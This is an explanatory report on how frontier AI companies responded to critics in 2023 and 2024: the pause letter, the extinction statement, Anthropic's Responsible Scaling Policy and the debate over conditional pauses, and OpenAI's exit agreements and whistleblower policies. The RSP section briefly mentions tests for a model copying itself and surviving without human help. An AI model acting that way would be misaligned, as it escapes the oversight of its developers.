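# How frontier AI companies respond to critics who want reform and critics who want development halted

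## Two kinds of critics and the ways a company can respond

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Outsiders have pressed them for years about the technology's dangers, most visibly since March 2023, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. Some critics want the companies to change how they work, while others want them to stop development. The companies have responded to both groups with arguments, new policies, labels, subpoenas and campaign money, and it is often unclear which criticism, if any, changed what a company did.

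Reform critics ask a company to change specific practices but accept that it will keep building AI. A typical demand is that, before releasing a model, the company publish a safety report describing how it tested the model for dangerous abilities and what it found. Halt advocates ask companies or governments to pause, stop or prohibit frontier AI development. A typical demand is that companies stop training models more capable than the ones they have.

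The two kinds of critics differ in what they demand, not in how worried they are. Encode's *Our values and priorities* warns of catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control, yet Encode spends its time negotiating the text of bills. Even the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* reproduces. People who work on AI safety sometimes draw a similar line. The essay *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* uses "moderates" for those who look for measures a company could easily adopt and "radicals" for those who want burdensome restrictions on development. "Radical" hints that the person has overestimated the risk, which is a reason to prefer a plainer term.

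### The groups

Four of the groups that recur in this history work mainly for reform. Encode, founded by Sneha Revanur, lobbies for AI laws and helped pass three state laws on frontier companies, in California, New York and Illinois. The Midas Project, a self-described watchdog nonprofit, used its first big campaign to ask Cognition, a startup that makes coding agents, to publish a policy on how it tests for risks. METR assesses what AI agents can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It publishes evidence more often than it makes demands, and it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does research, trains newcomers to the field and advocates safety standards.

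The other four want a halt, though they mean different things by it. Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) calls for a pause on frontier training and a long moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human experts at general tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, but its founders changed their minds about the danger, and it now campaigns against building such systems. PauseAI is a network of volunteers who lobby and hold peaceful protests, and its *FAQ* calls for an international pause enforced by a treaty. Stop AI wants a permanent ban and favours civil disobedience, such as barricading the entrances of AI offices. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) traces this method to British climate groups.

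| Group | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | New frontier training runs; all development of superintelligence | Training runs: until adequate oversight and safety rules exist. Superintelligence: at least 15 years, and until developers can offer satisfactory safety guarantees |
| PauseAI | General-purpose systems more powerful than current ones | Until developers know how to make them provably safe, and they are under democratic control |
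| MIRI | AI development altogether | Until someone solves alignment, the problem of making AI share human values |
| Stop AI | Every model at or above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, including those that already exist | Permanently |

PauseAI's proposal would leave almost all existing AI legal, while Stop AI would start by destroying any neural network whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly the figure for GPT-4. Stop AI would then lower the limit to 10^12, which is ten trillion times lower. A temporary pause still belongs in the same category as a permanent ban, because either would require a company to stop doing what it exists to do. Sterri and Skjelbred, who study policies for surviving advanced AI, likewise count temporary moratoria as bans.

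The two kinds of critics also bargain differently. Encode, which wants reform, gave up a requirement for outside audits that industry had lobbied to remove from California's SB 53 so that the bill would pass. It then lobbied to put one into the Illinois law. Advocates of a halt have less to concede. PauseAI argues that a movement cannot rally behind a hedged list of policy options and "needs one clear, defensible demand."

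Several groups call for both reform and a halt. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a safety report, and that June PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) names a moratorium as the ultimate goal, but the protest asked the company only for a definition of "deployment" that covers any model the public can use, a timetable for safety reports, and the names of the outside bodies that test each model. In August, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) repeated these demands, which people can support without believing in a pause. The letter lists 63 parliamentarians as signatories, while Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025) reported 60.

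The Future of Life Institute combines the two kinds of criticism even more clearly. It wants OpenAI to stop frontier training, but it also publishes advice on how OpenAI should be run. *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, recommends ways for each company to raise its score. It recommends, for instance, that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Revanur was one of the graders, and Encode lists the institute among its funders. Because the two camps share people, money and demands this often, it is safer to classify demands than organisations. PauseAI makes a reform demand when it asks for a missing report and a halt demand when it asks for a treaty.

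### Safety frameworks

Many of the reform demands concern safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do when they find them. METR prototyped the idea of requiring developers to have stronger protections in place the more a model can do in tests. Many developers have since adopted policies of this kind.

Some frameworks have included a conditional halt. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes OpenAI's framework as requiring the company to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. A critic who asks a company to keep such a promise is still a reform critic, because the company may go on building until a test result triggers the clause. But these promises are the closest the two camps come to common ground, so both have reason to care whether companies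 keep them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

### What a company can do

A company can stay silent, which is hard to interpret because the reason could be contempt, legal caution or a change that managers are still drafting. It can respond to the argument and explain why it agrees or refuses. It can apologise. It can also change a policy, though the change may go against the critic, as it did with the pause commitments.

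Other responses concern the critic. A company can call the critic a "doomer", a usually dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause catastrophe. The opposite label is "accelerationist", for someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible with few restrictions. A company can also make claims about the critic's motives or funding, such as that a rival or a rich donor is behind the campaign. Such claims may be true and relevant. METR, for example, discloses that it takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models, and readers can reasonably take that into account. But claims about motives or funding do not answer the criticism.

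Legal action and political spending make it harder to criticise AI companies. Zershaaneh Qureshi recounts in the introduction to an interview with Revanur that OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel at his home in 2025. Encode has also faced an anti-regulation lobby backed by $125 million.

A company can combine these responses, so its tone is poor evidence of what it did about a criticism. It can mock a critic in public and adopt the critic's proposal a month later, or thank the critic warmly and change nothing.

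### Five checks

A company acted on a criticism if it made a matching change afterwards and the record gives reason to think the criticism contributed. Five checks make that definition usable:

1. The criticism came before the change.
2. The change matches what the critic asked for.
3. The company, or someone on its staff, acknowledged the criticism.
4. The change cost the company something: money, time, secrecy or freedom to act.
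5. No law, competitor's move or incident explains the change better.

A criticism must meet the timing and match checks to pass. The other checks supply evidence, and a criticism can pass without meeting all of them. Acknowledgement in particular can mislead. A company may not credit critics who influenced it because it doesn't want to encourage them, or it may credit critics who had no influence because it likes to be seen listening. The cost check helps distinguish a change in conduct from an announcement.

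Timing alone cannot show whose pressure influenced the companies. PauseAI points out that it announced its first protest, outside OpenAI, on 5 May 2023, that OpenAI first wrote about existential risk on 22 May, and that staff of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the extinction statement on 30 May. It concludes that the companies were reacting to others who had raised the alarm. That may be true, but Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent researchers in the field, had already left Google on 1 May to warn about the same danger.

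Law is the most common rival explanation. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. But reform critics helped write some of those laws, which complicates the explanation. If Encode persuades a legislature to require a report and a company then publishes one, Encode has influenced the legislature rather than the company, which was obeying the law.

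A hypothetical case shows how the checks work together. Suppose a company called Fernhill releases a model in March without a safety report. In April a watchdog group asks it to publish a report on the day of every release and to name its outside testers. Fernhill promises both in July, and in September it releases its next model with a report that names two testers. The change came after the criticism and matches what the group requested. Fernhill's head of policy acknowledged the criticism in July, writing that the watchdog "had a point". The company also gave something up to make the change, delaying the September release by nine days to finish the report.

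The change may also have other causes. Suppose a state law will require release-day reports from the following January. Fernhill would have had to publish them soon anyway, so the watchdog can claim at most that the reports came some months early. The law does not mention outside testers, and no competitor names its own, so the criticism is the best available explanation for Fernhill's decision to name them. We can conclude that Fernhill acted on the demand for names, but the evidence that it acted on the demand for reports is weaker. If the law instead took effect in July and the head of policy had not made the remark, we would no longer have good grounds for crediting the criticism with the reports, even though Fernhill's conduct would be exactly the same.

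### The radical flank effect

Suppose also that a second group had spent that spring outside Fernhill's office demanding that it stop training models altogether. Fernhill kept training them, so the second group fails the check on matching, as halt advocates almost always will. Yet the protest may be why Fernhill's managers read the watchdog's letter with some relief, an effect the five checks would not detect.

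Researchers on social movements study radical flank effects, which the sociologist Herbert Haines defines in *Radical Flank Effects* as the harm or benefit that radical groups' actions bring to the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate groups. Whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate outside audiences find its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. PauseAI may seem radical because of its objective, even though its marches are ordinary, while Stop AI may seem radical because of its tactics as well.

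The theory allows two opposite predictions. Radicals may make moderates look acceptable, because a request for a safety report seems modest next to a demand to shut down, and a company gains by being seen to deal with moderates. Or radicals may discredit moderates, because the audience does not distinguish between the two groups and turns against the whole cause.

Haines, in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, challenged the popular view that Black militants had mainly hurt the American civil rights movement. Morgan (1990) explains in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that Haines tested this view by examining outside funding from sources such as churches, unions, foundations and corporations. Haines found that moderate organisations' funding rose as the radical groups emerged.

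Later experiments have had mixed results. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports experiments that found this effect. But in six experiments on movements including animal rights and anti-abortion campaigns, Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest made people identify less with the cause, according to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Both findings can be right, because someone may become less sympathetic to a cause after watching its most disruptive members and still prefer the moderates to them.

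People in AI safety worry that one group's actions could discredit others. OpenAI's San Francisco offices once went into lockdown over a threat purportedly made by an activist, whom Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes as reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, but an audience may not distinguish between such groups. PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations with different leaders, and a commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* doubted that the public would ever notice the difference.

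If halt advocates help reform critics, AI companies can be expected to grant reform demands while keeping their distance from anyone who wants a halt. If halt advocates hurt reform critics, companies can be expected to use the halt advocates' reputation to dismiss them both. Neither pattern would settle which prediction is right. Haines studied donors and the experiments studied the public, whereas an AI company is the target of the protest, has revenue at stake, and may grant a small demand simply because it is small.

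## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the first safety frameworks (2023)

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI companies to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks earlier. The pause had to be verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Companies could continue refining and selling their existing systems.

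The letter also called for reforms. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Governments would meanwhile set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make developers liable for harm. Some of these ideas came from OpenAI, which had written in February that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter said that point was "now".

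Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Bengio signed it, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Elon Musk, who launched his own frontier AI company, xAI, that July. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures. At launch, pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. An early draft also wrongly stated that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. The letter did not define "more powerful", but the FAQ suggested measuring it by the computation used in a training run.

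### How the companies replied

OpenAI first responded through a spokesperson, Hannah Wong, who told WIRED that the company had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety after training it and was not training GPT-5 (*In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, 2023). On 13 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained by video at an MIT event that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune repeated the remark when he signed another open letter in May (*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023). Altman also said that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 "for some time" and that its work on top of GPT-4 raised safety issues the letter had left out (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*).

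For a while, OpenAI was not doing the main thing the letter asked it to stop. But this does not count as acting on the criticism, because OpenAI described a schedule it already had, and Altman did not promise a six-month wait or any way to verify one.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose company owned DeepMind, objected on practical grounds. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports a podcast interview in which Pichai was asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. He replied that this would mean little if other companies carried on, and that no pause could work "without getting governments involved". The letter had already addressed this problem by calling for a government moratorium, but Pichai endorsed only regulation. He thought the letter was meant as a "conversation starter".

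Anthropic neither accepted nor rejected the letter's call for a pause. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reports that a company spokesperson called it "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety and pointed to an earlier blog post. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was blunter in a podcast interview that October. He said he had some sympathy with people who wanted to stop, but called an indefinite or fixed-term pause an "extreme position" that "doesn't make much sense to me either".

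Some critics of the industry disliked the letter too. Kahn also quotes Emily Bender, a linguist and long-standing critic of large language models, who thought it fed the hype about AI and distracted from harms such as the concentration of power. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that it would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. A company that wanted to refuse the pause could therefore cite these critics.

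No pause followed. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop executives, who were locked in a "race to the bottom".

### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which declares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta, and Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, did not sign either, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).

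A company head could sign the extinction statement and refuse the pause letter without contradiction, because the statement named a danger but asked nobody in particular to act on it and set no limit on training or deadline. Altman could sign it without changing his public position, since he had written in February that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential", as Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) pointed out when the letter appeared.

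Someone can also believe that AI might kill everyone and still think it a mistake for their own company to stop, because stopping alone would give the lead to any less careful rivals that carried on. Anthropic's further reason was that safety research needs access to the most capable models. In *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) called work with such models "an essential ingredient" in finding new ways to reduce the risk.

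A less charitable explanation is that warning about future systems gives the people who build them free publicity without limiting the products they sell today. The signatures fit both explanations. A company's willingness to accept a limit that could hurt its business would be better evidence, and Anthropic offered such a limit that September.

### How the first RSP made the pause conditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level sets out the safeguards a company must have before it builds or releases a model with certain dangerous abilities. The policy concerns catastrophes that a model directly causes, meaning roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

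Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2, the level for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that test for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

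ASL-3 required two main safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that even a state could steal them only at significant expense. Before Anthropic could release the model, world-class experts had to try, and fail, to get it to help cause a catastrophe.

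The policy also had to ensure that Anthropic noticed dangerous abilities in time. Anthropic promised to test a model every three months, and whenever its "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also accounts for better techniques, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would reach the warning level just after one test and grow almost fourfold before the next, which would still leave it a factor of about 1.5 below the dangerous level.

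If a model triggered a test and the safeguards were ready, training could continue. If they were not, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it concluded that the test was too cautious, it would write better tests, update the policy and resume. Otherwise training would stay halted until Anthropic defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

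| | The pause letter | Anthropic's first RSP |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops | Every AI company | Anthropic |
| When | Immediately | When a test shows a model close to the next level and the safeguards are not ready |
| What is off limits | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Further training of the model that set off the test |
| When training resumes | After at least six months | When the safeguards are in place, or Anthropic decides the test was too cautious |
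| Who checks | The pause is public and verifiable, and outside experts audit the new protocols | An internal officer, who reports to the board and to a trust whose members have no financial stake |

The letter and the RSP differ most in where they place the burden of proof. The letter called for developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks would be manageable, whereas the RSP allowed Anthropic to keep building until a test gave it a reason to stop.

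On paper, the promise was still serious. Anthropic ruled out the most obvious excuse in a footnote, which said that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped frame the original idea and later joined Anthropic, has since said that RSPs were never meant as a promise to pause regardless of what everyone else did. That is hard to reconcile with the footnote, as readers pointed out in the comments under *RSPs are pauses done right*.

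Anthropic stressed different parts of the policy to different audiences. It assured customers that the RSP would not disrupt its products. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that the commitment to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Both descriptions were accurate in 2023, since no model had reached the threshold. By the time Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, other companies had written their own frameworks. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In a later review posted under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the reviewer thought the RSP had probably done much to spread such policies, but that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly because it did not strictly require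 a pause.

### "Pauses done right" or poor risk management?

Safety researchers debated conditional pauses for much of that October. Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) argued for them. Hubinger disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy.

Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause, as opposed to a permanent stop, must have some idea of when it should end, and should campaign to get that condition written into RSPs. He thought companies could act on a specific condition but not on a demand as vague as "a pause". He also thought they would more readily give up possible future profits than present ones, so it made sense to get their promises before the limits began to restrict them. Governments could then turn the promises into law. If nobody could meet the safety conditions, development would stop entirely.

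The plan depends on tests, which Hubinger acknowledged were limited. He thought researchers could already test whether a model was able to do something dangerous, but could not yet reliably test whether it would try. His plan would eventually require companies to understand their models well enough to determine whether they would try, and would block further scaling until they did.

Several commenters rejected his starting point. One suggested that training should resume when scientists have a much clearer idea of how to build AI that doesn't threaten humanity with extinction. The commenter argued that nobody can turn that into a benchmark yet, so a call for a pause has to stay somewhat vague. I think this fairly answers the charge of vagueness, but a company still wouldn't know what it would have to show.

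Simeon Campos's *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) came out eleven days after Hubinger's post. Campos had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. In these industries, he explained, a company first states how much risk is acceptable and then shows that its risk is lower. American regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years.

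RSPs contain no such number. Anthropic wrote in its policy that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world, and Campos asked whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Without a figure, nobody can tell afterwards whether a company managed the risk badly or was unlucky. He also objected that RSPs had no systematic method for finding risks the companies hadn't thought of.

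Campos's other main objection was to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company continue dangerous development because its rivals are worse. He argued that the clause "kills commitments" because every company thinks it is one of the good ones. This objection applied more to the general template for RSPs than to Anthropic's policy, which he acknowledged included only a weakened version of the clause.

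Campos wanted companies to rename RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and wanted independent forecasters to estimate how likely an ASL-3 model was to be stolen or misused. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, supported his point about missing numbers, and its top recommendation was verifiable risk thresholds.

Hubinger and Campos both thought voluntary promises were not enough and wanted governments to step in. They disagreed about what a weak first version would lead to. Hubinger expected early successes to make stronger rules easier to pass, while Campos feared that policymakers would see the word "responsible" and assume companies had the risks under control.

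By early 2025 Hubinger's route looked less promising. A reviewer of his post observed that Anthropic had still not set out its ASL-4 requirements and that durable regulation seemed unlikely soon. The reviewer thought "pauses done right" might roughly describe government-enforced RSPs, but not voluntary ones.

### Did the pause letter shape the frameworks?

The pause letter came early enough to have influenced Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The letter appeared in March 2023 and the RSP in September. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amodei said he had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months, which suggests that drafting began after the letter.

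Anthropic's RSP was a poor match for the pause letter's requests. Anthropic did not stop training, and the RSP allowed it to build models more powerful than GPT-4. The policy came closer to the letter's request for safety protocols, but Anthropic wrote it for itself, whereas the letter called for a protocol that companies would share and outsiders would audit.

In its policy, Anthropic thanks ARC Evals, the group that became METR, and mentions government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. Amodei also said the idea for the policy came from the Alignment Research Center, then ARC Evals' parent organisation. The center had tested GPT-4 before its release, so testing models for dangerous abilities was under way before the pause letter came out.

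Amodei spent time on the policy, a co-founder spent half their time on it for three months, and several Anthropic teams had to hire quickly to have a chance of meeting its ASL-3 requirements. But the policy did not delay any training in 2023.

Two other developments, together with ARC Evals' work, also explain the RSP well enough without the letter. In July, Anthropic and other companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that overlapped heavily with the ASL-2 measures, and the British government was promoting "responsible capability scaling" before its November summit. There is much stronger evidence that Anthropic acted on ARC Evals' proposal than that it acted on the letter, though ARC Evals was as much a collaborator as a critic.

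The letter may still have helped indirectly. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which ARC Evals published a week after Anthropic's policy, says such policies should appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry. Their designers therefore had halt advocates in mind. Companies may also have found a conditional pause more reasonable once thousands of people had demanded an unconditional one. This would be a radical flank effect, but nobody can check what Anthropic would have done without the letter.

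On 26 October, ARC Evals revised its page in response to readers who worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause "if it could be achieved globally and ...". In the new wording, ARC Evals stated that RSPs were not a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

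## Non-disparagement agreements, the employees' open letter and California's SB 1047 (2024)

Employees can often tell whether their company is following its safety framework, but outsiders rarely can. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the requirement within a week. Current and former staff of several companies then asked for the freedom to speak about risks. Meanwhile, a California state senator was trying to make safety frameworks compulsory through SB 1047, which never became law.

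### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employers often ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, when they give them severance pay. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published by Vox on 17 May, reported that OpenAI's much harsher version forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned as pay, which were often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, confirmed that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing.

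After the article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company thought this was a new policy. When Piper asked whether it was new, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May Altman apologised on X. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he was "genuinely embarrassed", and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In a leaked message to staff, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier.

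On 22 May Vox published company documents that made these accounts harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and several passages allowed OpenAI to take back former employees' shares or stop them from selling. Kwon had signed a separation letter that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose their shares. Vox also found that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign. When one former employee refused and looked for a lawyer, the company threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasions when staff of a private company can sell their shares.

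Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). By that evening OpenAI had told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on Thursday 23 May the company wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. The release from the clauses did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

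Altman may have signed the papers without reading every clause, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the provisions got into them without his knowledge. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of company practices. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

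Whatever Altman knew, OpenAI responded to this criticism within a week by reversing the practice that Vox had described, and it apologised. No law had changed and no competitor had moved first. The best alternative explanation is that staff had already spotted the problem, as Kwon said, but OpenAI's statement that it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now" suggests that spotting it had not been enough on its own. OpenAI gave up its legal hold over most former staff, but the change cost it little money. The company did not promise to keep tender offers open to people who criticised it. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

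### Anthropic's admission

That July, members of LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, accused Anthropic of having secret non-disparagement agreements of its own. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity but had routinely put them in severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic now thought this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms "since June 1st". He added that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns.

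McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. One reader called this "a straightforward lie", because the agreements that reader had seen plainly forbade any mention. In a second reply, which appears in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, he said Anthropic was not claiming that it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". The forum member habryka complained that this still didn't answer whether Anthropic had asked employees to sign one. Anthropic would also keep honouring its mutual agreements.

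By McCandlish's account, Anthropic began removing the clauses in June, nine days after OpenAI released its former staff from theirs. The forum critics cannot be credited with the removal, and the scandal at OpenAI is a likelier cause. But the critics probably got Anthropic to admit the practice publicly and to tell former employees that they could talk about it. McCandlish even asked readers to "keep up the pressure on us and other AI developers."

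The promise is still in force under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's RSP, which provides that no non-disparagement clause may stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, between OpenAI's retreat and Anthropic's admission, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, four of them current OpenAI staff. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

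The signers argued that companies know far more than the public about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated.

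They made four demands, which OpenAI and Anthropic have met to different degrees:

| What the signers asked for | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that bar criticism about risks, and no use of vested equity to punish it | Dropped its standard clause in May 2024, before the letter, but kept mutual agreements | Began removing clauses on 1 June 2024, and its RSP now bars any that could deter people from raising safety concerns in public |
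| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | An anonymous line since April 2024, run by the Compliance team, which may pass safety concerns to a board committee | An anonymous line for breaches of the RSP, with quarterly updates to the board |
| Freedom to raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as trade secrets stay protected | Staff may report to any outside authority without telling the company first | A promise not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage public safety concerns |
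| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | Lists leaks of confidential information to the media as misconduct | A promise in the RSP to protect staff who report breaches internally |

The signers qualified the last demand by accepting that employees should not release confidential material unnecessarily and that, once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it before going public.

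OpenAI replied on the day of the letter. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that a spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and mentioned the company's anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024, so it existed before the letter.

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that whistleblowers had already complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator with a long record of defending whistleblowers, wrote to Altman about the same agreements. OpenAI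 denied that it had ever tried to stop staff from reporting to regulators. The employees' open letter may have contributed to the October policy, but its signers had not asked for publication, and the complaint and Grassley's letter were more recent.

OpenAI rewrote the policy in January 2026, expanding it from three pages to thirteen. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, had sent OpenAI thirteen recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version addressed eight of them at least partly. It also reported OpenAI's statement that the revision was already under way. The policy refers staff to California's SB 53, a law with whistleblower protections that the governor had signed the previous September, and this law explains the rewrite at least as well as the criticism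 does.

Under the longer policy, the company still decides how to handle complaints about itself. Compliance can conclude that the right people have already considered a safety concern and close the matter. AIWI found no way for employees to appeal and no commitment that would clearly give them legal rights beyond those they already had.

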